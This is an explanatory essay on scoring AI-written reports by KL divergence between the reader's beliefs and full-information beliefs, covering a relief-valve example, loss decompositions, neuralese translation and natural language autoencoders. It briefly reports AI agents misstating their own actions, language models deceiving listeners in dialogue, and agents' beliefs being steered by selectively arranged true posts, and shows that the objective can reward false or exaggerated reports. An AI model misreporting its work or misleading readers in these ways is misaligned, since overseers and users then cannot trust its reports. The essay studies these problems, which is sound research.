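# Belief-divergence objectives: training reports without knowing the reader's goals

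## Why judge a report by the reader's beliefs when the reader's goals are unknown?

A belief-divergence objective trains a machine to describe its observations in a short report, which is scored by its effect on the reader's beliefs. The objective compares the probabilities the reader holds after reading the report with those that all of the machine's observations would justify. The score gets worse the more the two differ. This is practical because a developer can apply the objective without knowing what the reader wants or is about to decide.

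A small example shows what the rule is for. Take a cooling system with a relief valve, which opens to let off pressure and should then close. If it sticks open, coolant drains away. An automated controller reads dozens of sensors and shows the operator a single line of text. The operator can shut a backup valve on the same pipe, which stops any leak but interrupts production, or can leave things alone. Suppose that the valve has in fact probably stuck, and that each of these lines is true:

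- "The relief valve has received the command to close."
- "The water level is above normal."
- "The pipe behind the relief valve is hot."

An operator who reads about the command will most likely assume the valve is shut and do nothing. The water level doesn't indicate a leak, but the hot pipe does, because escaping coolant heats it.

Something close to this happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve failed to close, and the light in the control room accurately showed that the signal to close it had been sent, but not whether it had closed. The operators relied on the light, and the leak ran for more than two hours. They also watched the water level in the pressurizer (the tank that keeps the system's pressure steady), feared that the plant was filling with water,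 and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the supply.

Language models make the same kind of mistake when they read. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He et al., 2026) tested 14 models on sets of truthful posts, arranged to suggest a rumour that no post established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Plain falsehood is a separate and common problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users of AI agents described, 10.3% of the reports concerned agents that had misstated their own actions. A fact-checker with access to the logs could catch those misstatements, but would find no error in the lines about the valve.

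### Rewarding good decisions

If some true lines lead to bad decisions, the obvious fix is to reward the machine for lines that lead to good ones. To do that, the developer needs the reader's utility function, a table of numbers giving each action's value to the reader in each possible state of the world.

In the operator's table, leaving the backup valve open might have a utility of 0 if the relief valve has closed and −100 if it has stuck, while shutting the backup valve has a utility of −10 either way. An action's expected utility is the average of its values, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard rule as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. If the probability of a stuck valve is p, leaving the backup valve open has an expected utility of −100p and shutting it has −10. Shutting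 it is therefore better when p is above 10%, the operator's action threshold. Suppose the sensors together justify a probability of 80%. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of −80, compared with −10 for shutting the valve, so an operator who does nothing has a regret of 70, the expected loss compared with the best action under full information. A developer with these numbers could simulate the operator and train the controller to minimize regret.

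Usually nobody knows the readers' payoffs, partly because a report has many readers. The line about the valve may go to the operator, to a planner who orders spare parts and to a safety inspector, who all have different things to lose. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a company that supplies forecasts. The company often picks a model without knowing each customer's payoffs, and one model may have to serve many unlike decisions at once. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster in the same position, who announces a chance of rain each morning. Users take the forecast at face value and pick the action that suits them best, and the forecaster never learns what they stood to gain or lose.

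Reports also outlive the decision that prompted them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point about science in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Other writers had argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. The same probability might be enough to pass a batch of roller-skate bearings but too low to pass a batch of polio vaccine. Jeffrey replied that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" contains nothing about what the vaccine is for. It might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a level of confidence that is ample for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A general scientific law bears on so many choices that there is no single answer to how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. Jeffrey suggested that scientists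 assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Belief-divergence objectives similarly judge a report by the reader's beliefs and leave the decisions to the reader.

Even a single reader with a single decision may never have written down their goals, and a wrong guess matters. If the loss assigned to the interruption rises from 10 to 85, the operator's threshold rises to 85%. At a probability of 80%, the best choice is then to leave the backup valve open. The line about the command leads to the same choice by convincing the operator that nothing is wrong, so a reward for good decisions would give that line the maximum score.

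This last problem remains even when the utilities are right. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated a game in which a listener picks one of three objects. An object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and a speaker who knows these values may announce one of them, truly or falsely. A speaker whose only aim was to give the listener accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener found the best object half the time. A speaker whose aim was to get the best object chosen told the truth only 33% of the time, and the listener's success rate rose to 77%. For example, saying that circles are worth 2 when they are worth 1 can tip the listener towards a circle that happens to be the best object on offer. But the listener keeps the false belief, and across other sets of three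 objects the same messages earned the listener an average of 0.486 per choice, against 0.539 with the truthful speaker. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, chose to translate messages between artificial agents by the beliefs the messages produce, not the actions, because of a similar worry.

The simulation also contains evidence for judging reports by the reader's goals. Sumers and colleagues tried a speaker that maximized the listener's expected earnings with all nine objects in view, as a stand-in for a wide range of future choices. It told the truth about 53% of the time, and its listener earned 0.949 per choice, well above the 0.539 from accurate beliefs alone. These listeners are simple programs that believe whatever they hear, so the figures would not carry over to a suspicious operator. Still, the listener earned much more when the speaker knew what it valued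 across enough of its decisions. The main reason to score beliefs instead is that people writing or training reports rarely have that knowledge.

### Measuring the reader's beliefs

Before scoring a reader's beliefs, a developer has to specify what those beliefs are about, which is called the target variable. Here, the target variable is whether the relief valve has stuck.

A prior is the probability that someone holds before new evidence arrives, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose the operator's prior for a stuck valve is 5%, and the pipe gets hot in 57% of cases with a stuck valve and 2% of cases without one. A stuck valve with a hot pipe then has probability 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.0285, and a closed valve with a hot pipe has probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Once the operator learns that the pipe is hot, only these two cases remain, so the posterior for a stuck valve is 0.0285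 / (0.0285 + 0.019) = 60%. Many relief valves stay open because the command never arrived, so the line reporting that it did arrive lowers the operator's probability, say to 2%.

These figures are the reader's posterior after each report. The full-information posterior, given every sensor reading, is 80%.

Log loss scores a prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability the person gave to the actual outcome. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An operator who thinks there is a 2% chance that the valve is stuck has a loss of 3.91 if it is stuck and 0.02 if it is not.

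Log loss is one of many proper scores, which means that people get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, point out that almost any decision problem yields a proper score, which is the loss from the action that a person's stated probabilities recommend. The score based on the operator's costs treats 2% and 9% alike, since both lie below the 10% threshold, and it requires the missing utility function. Log loss needs no list of actions, and it is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

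Nobody can expect a log loss of zero when the evidence leaves real doubt. If the right probability is 80%, even a reader who holds exactly 80% has an expected loss of

0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 nats.

This minimum is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The operator at 2% expects to do fine, but by the light of the full evidence the expected loss is

0.8 × 3.912 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 3.13 nats.

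The difference, 2.63 nats, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy) of the operator's beliefs from the right ones. It is the average extra log loss from using one distribution when another is correct. For a correct distribution P and a reader's distribution Q, the general formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible values y of the target variable. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters: with the 2% and the 80% swapped, the result would be 1.48.

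The lines about the valve then compare as follows, with the operator's original costs of 10 and 100.

| What the operator reads | Probability of a stuck valve | Action | Regret | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5% | leave alone | 70 | 1.91 |
| the command to close arrived | 2% | leave alone | 70 | 2.63 |
| the water level is above normal | 5% | leave alone | 70 | 1.91 |
| the pipe is hot | 60% | shut the backup valve | 0 | 0.09 |

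By this measure, the true statement about the command is worse than silence. It is also worse than the useless remark about the water level, a difference that does not appear in the regret column.

Mutual information is the expected drop in one quantity's entropy from observing another. At the 5% prior, the state of the valve has an entropy of 0.199 nats. A hot pipe raises the operator's uncertainty, since 60% is closer to an even chance than 5% is, but hot pipes are rare, and a cool pipe lowers the uncertainty slightly. Averaged over both cases, the entropy falls to 0.135 nats. The mutual information between the pipe's temperature and the state of the valve is the difference, 0.064 nats, or about a third of the original entropy.

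### The proposal

The proposal is to train the machine to choose the report that brings the reader's posterior for the target variable as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the full-information posterior, and to leave the decision to the reader. As Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2023) explain in *Attention to Entropic Communication*, KL divergence measures the information lost when one state of knowledge degrades into another, and it has long been a common guide to choosing a message when a channel is too narrow for everything the sender knows.

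If a report could make the two posteriors match exactly, the reader's goals would hardly matter, because a reader with the right probabilities can combine them with any utilities. A one-line report about a whole plant cannot do that. It must leave something out, and none of the quantities defined above depends on what the reader cares about. Scarlett (2022), in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #1*, explains that information theory measures information by probabilities alone, without regard to its importance. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A remark about a passing cloud may be as good as one about an oncoming car if both are judged only by how much they reduce the friend's uncertainty about the world. Enßlin and colleagues add that a sender wastes capacity on details of situations in which the receiver's choice makes no difference.

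People seem to weigh both the accuracy of a listener's beliefs and the quality of the listener's decisions. In the experiments in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), speakers made graded trade-offs between the two when they conflicted. A machine that doesn't know the reader's goals has only the reader's beliefs to work with. In the valve example that was enough, since the line with the smallest divergence was also the one with no regret. But someone had picked that example's target variable with the operator's decision in mind, so it leaves open whether matching beliefs can replace knowing which facts matter to the reader's decision.

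## What does a belief-divergence objective reward and penalize?

The relief-valve comparison scored each line in a single situation, where the sensors justified a probability of 80%. During training the machine meets many situations, and the objective averages the divergence over all of them. That average is the sum of two losses. One is the information about the target variable that the report leaves out, and the other comes from the reader's mistakes in interpreting it. The objective penalizes nothing else, so it has no separate term for false statements.

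### Splitting the objective

Write T for the target variable, X for everything the machine observed and M for the report. P stands for the correct probabilities and Q for the reader's. The objective is then

L = E[D(P(T|X) ‖ Q(T|M))],

where E is the average over situations and over the reports the machine sends in them. The machine writes the report from X alone, so the report holds no news about T for anyone who has already seen X.

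The split compares the actual reader with an ideal one, who knows how common each situation is and what the machine writes in each. After reading a report, the ideal reader holds the correct posterior P(T|M). By the definition of KL divergence, L is the average of ln P(T|X) − ln Q(T|M). Subtracting ln P(T|M) and adding it back gives

L = E[ln P(T|X) − ln P(T|M)] + E[ln P(T|M) − ln Q(T|M)].

The average of −ln P(T|M) is H(T|M), the entropy of T that remains after an ideal reading of the report. The average of −ln P(T|X) is H(T|X), the entropy that remains given everything the machine observed. The left-hand average is therefore H(T|M) − H(T|X). Since the mutual information I(T;X) is H(T) − H(T|X) and I(T;M) is H(T) − H(T|M), this difference equals I(T;X) − I(T;M).

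X does not appear in the right-hand average. Over all the occasions on which the machine sends a particular report, T takes its values with the frequencies P(T|M), so this average is the KL divergence of the reader's posterior from the ideal reader's. Altogether,

L = [I(T;X) − I(T;M)] + E[D(P(T|M) ‖ Q(T|M))].

The difference in square brackets is the information loss, and the expected divergence after it is the misreading loss. Neither can be negative.

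Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove the same identity for classifiers, with the classifier's score as the report. In their example, an event has a 90% probability in one group and 10% in another, and the groups are equally common. A classifier that assigns everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, so there is no misreading loss. But it doesn't distinguish between the groups, which causes an information loss of 0.37 nats. They also show that recalibration, which replaces each score with the frequency observed at that score, removes only misreading loss, and that recovering lost information requires a different score. For reports, this means that teaching readers how to interpret the machine can't restore information the report left out.

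Omitting a detail that has no bearing on T adds nothing to the information loss, so two situations can share a report without loss if they justify the same probabilities for T. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) reached this from another direction. They looked for a code that keeps as little information as possible about X and as much as possible about T, with a parameter β setting the trade-off. In the best code, the probability of using codeword M for situation X is proportional to M's overall probability times exp(−β D(P(T|X) ‖ P(T|M))). They derived the KL divergence from this trade-off rather than assuming it as a measure of error. Their receiver is always the ideal reader, so misreading loss does not arise.

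A reader who understands every sentence but starts from a wrong prior still incurs misreading loss, because the ideal reader knows the true base rates.

### A reporter that names only sound parts

Suppose a machine has two parts, each faulty with probability 0.2, independently of the other. The reporter has inspected both, and the target variable is the condition of both parts. The reporter's policy is to name the sound parts and say nothing about the faulty ones, so every report is true. If both are sound (probability 0.64), the report is "A and B are sound". If only A is sound (0.16), it is "A is sound", and likewise for B. If both are faulty (0.04), the report is blank.

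A reader who knows the policy loses no information, because silence about a part means that it is faulty. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (No and Weissman, 2017) gives the information loss as H(X) − H(M), the entropy of the situations minus the entropy of the reports, when the target is the whole of X and the situation determines the report. Here four situations lead to four different reports, so both entropies are 1.00 nats and the loss is zero.

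A naive reader believes what the report states and draws no conclusion from silence. On reading "A is sound", this reader still gives B a 0.2 chance of being faulty, when the correct probability is 1. The divergence is

1 × ln(1/0.2) = ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

If both parts are faulty, the naive reader gives the actual state a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the divergence is ln 25, or twice as much. The average is

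2 × 0.16 × 1.61 + 0.04 × 3.22 = 0.64 nats,

which is 1.61 times the 0.4 faulty parts that one expects in a pair. All of it is misreading loss. A naive reader with a wrong prior does worse still: one who thinks that only 2% of parts are faulty loses ln 50, or 3.91 nats, per faulty part.

Other policies give the following average losses, in nats.

| The reporter names | Reader who knows the policy | Naive reader |
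|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| only sound parts | 0 | 0.64 |
| only faulty parts | 0 | 0.36 |
| each part, with its condition | 0 | 0 |

If the reader knows the reporter's policy, the objective scores the three informative policies equally. If the reader is naive, stating everything scores best, and a reporter that can state only the faults or only the sound parts scores better by stating the faults, which are rarer and more surprising. A reporter that hides every fault still scores 0.36 nats better than one that says nothing, because the naive reader learns something about the sound parts. A developer who saw only that improvement might think the reporter was doing well, although the naive reader never learns of any fault. Choosing which of the two readers to simulate is a separate problem.

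### Training on what happened

The objective requires P(T|X), the full-information posterior, and developers often have no way to calculate it. They may be able to wait instead. If a technician later opens the pipe and finds out whether the valve stuck, the developer can score the reader's log loss on the result. Its average is

E[−ln Q(T|M)] = L + H(T|X).

This follows from the definition of L, since E[−ln P(T|X)] is H(T|X). That entropy depends on the world and the sensors, not on the report, so the same reports minimize both quantities. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) uses the same fact when training one model on the probabilities of a fixed teacher model, where minimizing KL divergence is equivalent to minimizing expected log loss.

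Weather forecasters have long used a related decomposition of the expected score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) expresses this score as the uncertainty of the outcome, minus the forecast's resolution, plus a penalty for unreliability. With log loss, these three terms are H(T), I(T;M) and the misreading loss, respectively.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method based on the outcome version. A language model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer.

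A single outcome is a noisy measure of a report's quality. The operator who read about the command to close gives a 2% chance that the valve has stuck, and the one who read about the hot pipe gives 60%. When the valve has stuck, their log losses are 3.91 and 0.51. In the one case in five where it has closed, the losses are 0.02 and 0.92, so the misleading line about the command gets the better score. Only the average over many cases reliably ranks the two lines correctly.

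An advantage of training on outcomes is that it can correct the machine's own errors. Suppose a developer uses the machine's stated probabilities in place of P(T|X), and the machine gives a probability of 80% in cases where the valve has stuck only half the time. A reader who also believes 80% then has a divergence of zero. Training on outcomes would instead favour a reader who believes 50%, because that reader's average log loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.92 for the reader at 80%.

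The outcome must not depend on the report, and Band and colleagues explicitly assume this about their answers. The assumption fails if people act on the report before anyone checks the outcome. An operator who reads that the valve has probably stuck open may send someone to free it. If an inspector then finds it closed, a good report gets a bad score.

The score also has to be proper. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) measures a listener's beliefs by their absolute distance from the facts. That is reasonable in its dialogues, where the speaker knows the facts, such as whether a house for sale has a garage, but with real uncertainty it would reward false confidence. If a claim has an 80% probability of being true, a reader who believes it with 80% confidence has an expected distance of 0.32, while a reader who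 is certain it is true has an expected distance of 0.20.

Squared error is proper, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the split into information loss and misreading loss works for any proper loss. One argument for KL divergence in particular is that some readers will have a coarser question than the one the developer scored. Suppose the correct probabilities that part A, B or C has failed are 40%, 40% and 20%, while the reader holds 30%, 30% and 40%. The squared distance is 0.06, but it rises to 0.08 for someone who only asks whether C has failed, so a good score on the detailed question does not ensure an equally good score on the simple one. The KL divergence is 0.09 nats in both cases, and merging outcomes can never raise it. The objective also needs the best single belief for a mixture of situations to be the average of the beliefs they justify. Painsky and Wornell (2018),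 in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, note that, up to scale, only KL divergence has both properties.

### Which way round the divergence goes

L averages the reader's extra log loss using the full-information probabilities. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a linguistics paper, explains why. Log loss measures how surprised someone will be on learning the truth, and a helpful speaker wants the listener to be little more surprised than the speaker. The speaker doesn't yet know the truth, so has to average over the possibilities, and it makes sense to use the speaker's probabilities because they rest on more evidence than the listener's.

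Researchers call D(P‖Q), with the correct distribution first, the forward divergence and D(Q‖P) the reverse. They become infinite under opposite conditions:

- The forward divergence is infinite if the reader gives zero probability to something that the full evidence leaves possible.
- The reverse divergence is infinite if the reader gives any probability to something that the full evidence rules out.

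If the evidence leaves a 4% chance that the valve has stuck and the operator is certain it has closed, the forward divergence is infinite. If the evidence shows for certain that the valve has closed and the operator still gives a 4% chance that it hasn't, the forward divergence is only 0.04 nats, but the reverse divergence is infinite. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the forward direction places no penalty on probability given to impossible outcomes. The 0.04 nats arise because the operator gives only a 96% chance to what did happen.

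*On the Optimality of Vagueness* contains a case where the best thing to say depends on the direction of the divergence. A quantity lies between 0 and 8, and the listener starts with no idea which value is likely. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 8, and gives 4 a probability of 64%, 3 and 5 16% each, and the other four values 1% each. "Between 1 and 7" correctly excludes 0 and 8, but leaves the listener with equal probabilities for the other seven values. "Around 4" indicates the peak, but leaves 4% on each of the two impossible values. The forward divergence is 0.89 nats for "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 for "around 4", so "around 4" is the better choice. Reversing the divergence would favor "between 1 and 7", with a divergence of 1.27 nats, because the divergence for "around 4" would be infinite.

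The reverse direction would also train readers to be overconfident. Suppose the machine sends the same line in two equally common situations, one where the valve has certainly stuck and one where the chance is 50%. The correct belief after reading the line is a 75% chance that the valve has stuck. But any belief short of certainty gives some probability to a closed valve, which the evidence in the first situation rules out, so the average reverse divergence is infinite. Certainty that the valve has stuck gives an average of only 0.35 nats, so it is the optimum. The average forward divergence is lowest at 75%.

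Another problem with the reverse divergence is that training on it would hardly move readers who are confident and wrong. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the derivatives of both divergences, which determine how strongly training pushes on a belief. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the correct probability and q the reader's. As the reader's log-odds, ln[q/(1−q)], increase, the forward divergence changes at the rate q − p, and the reverse divergence changes at the rate q(1−q) times the gap between the reader's log-odds and the correct ones. For a reader at 0.1% when the correct probability is 80%, those rates are −0.80 and −0.008, so reverse training would push about a hundredth as strongly as forward training.

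### False sentences that inform

The forward divergence does penalize lies when the reader takes sentences literally. Such a reader gives zero probability to whatever a sentence excludes, so the divergence is infinite if the speaker considers any of those things possible. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* points out that the divergence indirectly enforces the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quality, the rule that speakers should not say what they believe to be false.

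Andreas and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which one language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and another can only describe a shape as having "few" or "many" sides. A listener who speaks the poorer language has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" reliably gets the right lever pulled, but "many", the true description, scores better on beliefs because a listener who hears "few" rules out the hexagon.

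But the protection depends on how the reader interprets the report, and the objective doesn't check the words against the facts. Suppose the reporter in the two-part example calls every sound part faulty and every faulty part sound. A reader who knows about the inversion recovers the condition of both parts exactly, so L is zero although every sentence is false. If the reader instead believes each statement with 99% confidence, L is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per part. The information loss is zero in both cases, since it depends only on which situations share a report.

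People often use mild versions of this. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber discuss people who look at a watch showing 3:08 and answer "It is 3:10". The answer is strictly false, but it is easier to process and may let the hearer draw all the conclusions they care about. If the target variable is whether the 3:15 train has left, the rounded time and the exact time both give zero divergence.

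Some evidence suggests that people also judge deception by its effect on beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 60 dialogues between language models. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with how far the dialogue had moved the listener's beliefs away from the facts, and at 0.61 with the number of false statements. The sample is small and a language model supplied the listener's beliefs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

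The objective can also reward exaggeration, which is harder to accept than rounding. If the correct probability that a valve has stuck is 80%, an operator who has seen many false alarms might read "there is an 80% chance that the valve has stuck" and settle on 40%, a divergence of 0.33 nats. The same operator might reach 80% only after reading "the valve has stuck". The objective then gives the overstatement a better score, even though it is false in one case out of five. A safety inspector who takes the overstatement at face value and settles on 99% has a divergence of 0.43 nats, but this doesn't count against the report unless the developer also scores the inspector's beliefs.

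## How have such objectives been used to put machine states into words?

The valve reports describe things that an operator could, in principle, check. Researchers have also used belief divergence to describe the signals inside neural networks, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Andreas and colleagues did this in 2017 with a dictionary of short phrases. In 2026, researchers used a closely related objective to train language models to write free text about their own internal states. The text is informative, but many of its claims are false.

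### A dictionary for messages between machines

Andreas and colleagues studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to play cooperative games. In their driving game, each agent steers a car to a goal without seeing the other car, so the two have to communicate to avoid a collision. At every step, each agent sends its partner a vector of 64 numbers. Training rewards success in the game without specifying what the numbers should mean, and the agents develop a private code, which the researchers call neuralese. An observer can't tell from the numbers whether a successful pair is exchanging coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection.

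Andreas and colleagues translate between English and neuralese, the messages agents send each other, by treating two messages as equivalent if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Machine translation usually learns from sentences paired with their translations, but no one knows both English and neuralese well enough to provide such pairs. Pairing the messages that people and agents send in the same situation isn't enough, because they may be following different strategies.

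Write s for the speaker's situation, c for what the listener can see and z for the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c),

where the sum runs over every situation s′ the speaker could be in. The factor p(s, c) is how often the two circumstances occur together, and p(z | s) is how often a speaker in situation s sends z. To estimate p(z | s), the researchers trained one small network to imitate the agents' choice of messages and fitted another to records of human play. A listener who knows these frequencies is the ideal reader of the previous section, so misreading plays no part in the comparison.

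The score for a human phrase z′ as a translation of z is

q(z, z′) = E[D(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))],

an average that gives most weight to situations in which an agent would be likely to send z and a person to use z′. The translation is the phrase with the lowest score. This is the forward divergence, with the belief from the original message in the place of the correct one.

Nobody can sum over every possible situation on the road, so the method uses samples. It draws a pair of circumstances (s, c) from the game, keeps c fixed, and draws some other situations the speaker might have been in. It then calculates both beliefs over this short list, rescales them so each sums to 1, and computes the divergence between them. The score is the weighted average over many draws.

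The hexagon example from the previous section shows a drawback of this approach. If all three shapes are equally likely, a listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Because the hexagon is large and the other many-sided shape is small, the listener can only guess which lever to pull. Belief matching still chooses "many" because the divergence for "few" is infinite, even though a listener who heard "few" would pull the right lever every time. Andreas and colleagues accept this drawback because they want people to understand the agents as well as work with them, and they prove that a low score limits the reward a listener can lose.

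They tested the dictionary on three games. In two of them, both players see either two colours or two photographs of birds, and the speaker has to indicate one. The human vocabulary for these games came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. For the third, a driving game, paid workers played 382 rounds in simulated fog and could send each other messages of one to three words.

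In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to pick the one the speaker had been in. For translations into English, the listener was a simple statistical model of a person. It agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving.

The researchers compared their dictionary with a random one and with direct translation, which picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where an agent sends the message. That phrase may tell the listener little, whereas belief matching can pick a rarer one, such as a phrase used only by the few players who give their position in the same way as the agents. Belief matching did better than both alternatives on colours and birds, whether the agent or the model human was speaking. With colours, the model human did slightly better on translated neuralese than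 on human descriptions, which suggests that the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart.

In the driving game, the fractions of correct guesses were as follows.

| Translation | From agents to the model human | From people to agents |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| direct | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| matching beliefs | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| none (speaker and listener share a language) | 0.77 | 0.85 |

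Belief matching was the only method that beat guessing, but only slightly, with a score of 0.57. This is weak evidence that a person would understand the translated messages, especially since the model human disagreed with real people almost a quarter of the time. The effect on driving was even smaller. When agents drove alongside recorded human players, belief matching earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for direct translation, and both completed 67% of the games.

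### Free text about a model's activations

A dictionary can only offer phrases that people have already used. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that limit by training a language model to write the description. As a language model reads a passage, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time, using two adapted copies of the model under study:

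- The verbalizer receives the activation in a place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it, known as an explanation.
- The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation.

Each round of training starts with an activation h, scaled to length 1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of it. For each explanation z, the reconstructor produces a vector u, and the verbalizer receives the reward

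r = −‖h − u‖²,

which is minus the squared distance between the two vectors. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of explanation that beat the others in its group. Meanwhile, ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor so that its vectors land closer to h. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains the reasoning behind this reward. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly, and the researchers count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

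The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not require readable English, and in some early runs the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this with a warm start and a penalty. Before reinforcement learning, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read the text leading up to each activation and guess what a model would be attending to at that point, then trained both copies on those guesses. During reinforcement learning, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from this initial style.

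### Squared error as log loss

In the terms used so far, the explanation is the report, the reconstructor is the reader, and the activation is the target variable. The developer already has the activation and can use it as the known outcome when scoring the reader. But the reconstructor outputs a single vector, and log loss is computed from probabilities.

The squared error amounts to a log loss if one assumes a particular kind of belief. Because both vectors have length 1,

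‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2u·h,

where u·h is the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is therefore 2u·h − 2. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for the opposite direction, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Now imagine a reader who, after reading z, spreads probability over the sphere of possible activations in a single hump centred on u:

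q(h | z) = C exp(κ u·h).

Here κ is a fixed number that sets how narrow the hump is, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln q(h | z) = (κ/2) r + a constant.

The explanation with the highest reward is thus the one that leads this reader to give the true activation the highest probability. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use this equivalence to show a limitation of the reward. The imagined reader can move the peak of its probability distribution, but can't widen it when the text is vague or split it when the text leaves two separate possibilities open.

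This matters because a reader restricted to one hump of fixed width misreads any text whose correct interpretation has a different shape. Splitting the objective into information loss and misreading loss shows that the log-likelihood, averaged over many activations, equals the mutual information between explanations and activations, minus the reader's misreading loss, plus a constant that the explanations cannot affect. Information that such a reader cannot use may therefore not raise the verbalizer's score.

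Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). An explanation that amounts to "horizontal" rules out up and down, so it provides ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. But right and left average to (0, 0), just as all four directions do. Whatever single vector the reconstructor chooses, its expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation, so an informative report gets the same score as an empty one.

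### Training a reader that can hold several possibilities

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation and has to work out what noise was added. This task is easier if the explanation rules out some of the activations that could have produced the noisy copy.

Suppose the true activation in the example is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). At the noise level in Lek and colleagues' illustration, the copy alone makes "right" 51% likely and "up" 44% likely. The best estimate lies between them and has a squared error of 0.44. Adding the explanation that the direction is horizontal rules out "up", raises the probability of "right" to 96%, and reduces the squared error to 0.008.

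In training, the noisy copy is

x_t = a x + b ε,

where x is the standardized activation, ε is random noise, and the squares of a and b add up to 1. The network predicts aε − bx, from which simple algebra recovers an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors of this estimate over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ,

with λ = ln(a²/b²) running from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost all signal). A standard result about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, guarantees that

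ln p(h | z) ≥ R(h, z) − c(h).

The term c(h) drops out because it is the same for every explanation of a given activation, and the verbalizer's explanations are compared only with others of the same activation. R can therefore replace the log-likelihood, without the restriction to a single peak. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about 0.69 nats higher than an uninformative explanation, which is the amount of information it provides.

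Lek and colleagues found that most of the signal for ranking explanations came from intermediate noise levels. With almost no noise, the copy already reveals the activation, so the text hardly helps, while pure noise reduces the task to guessing a single vector again.

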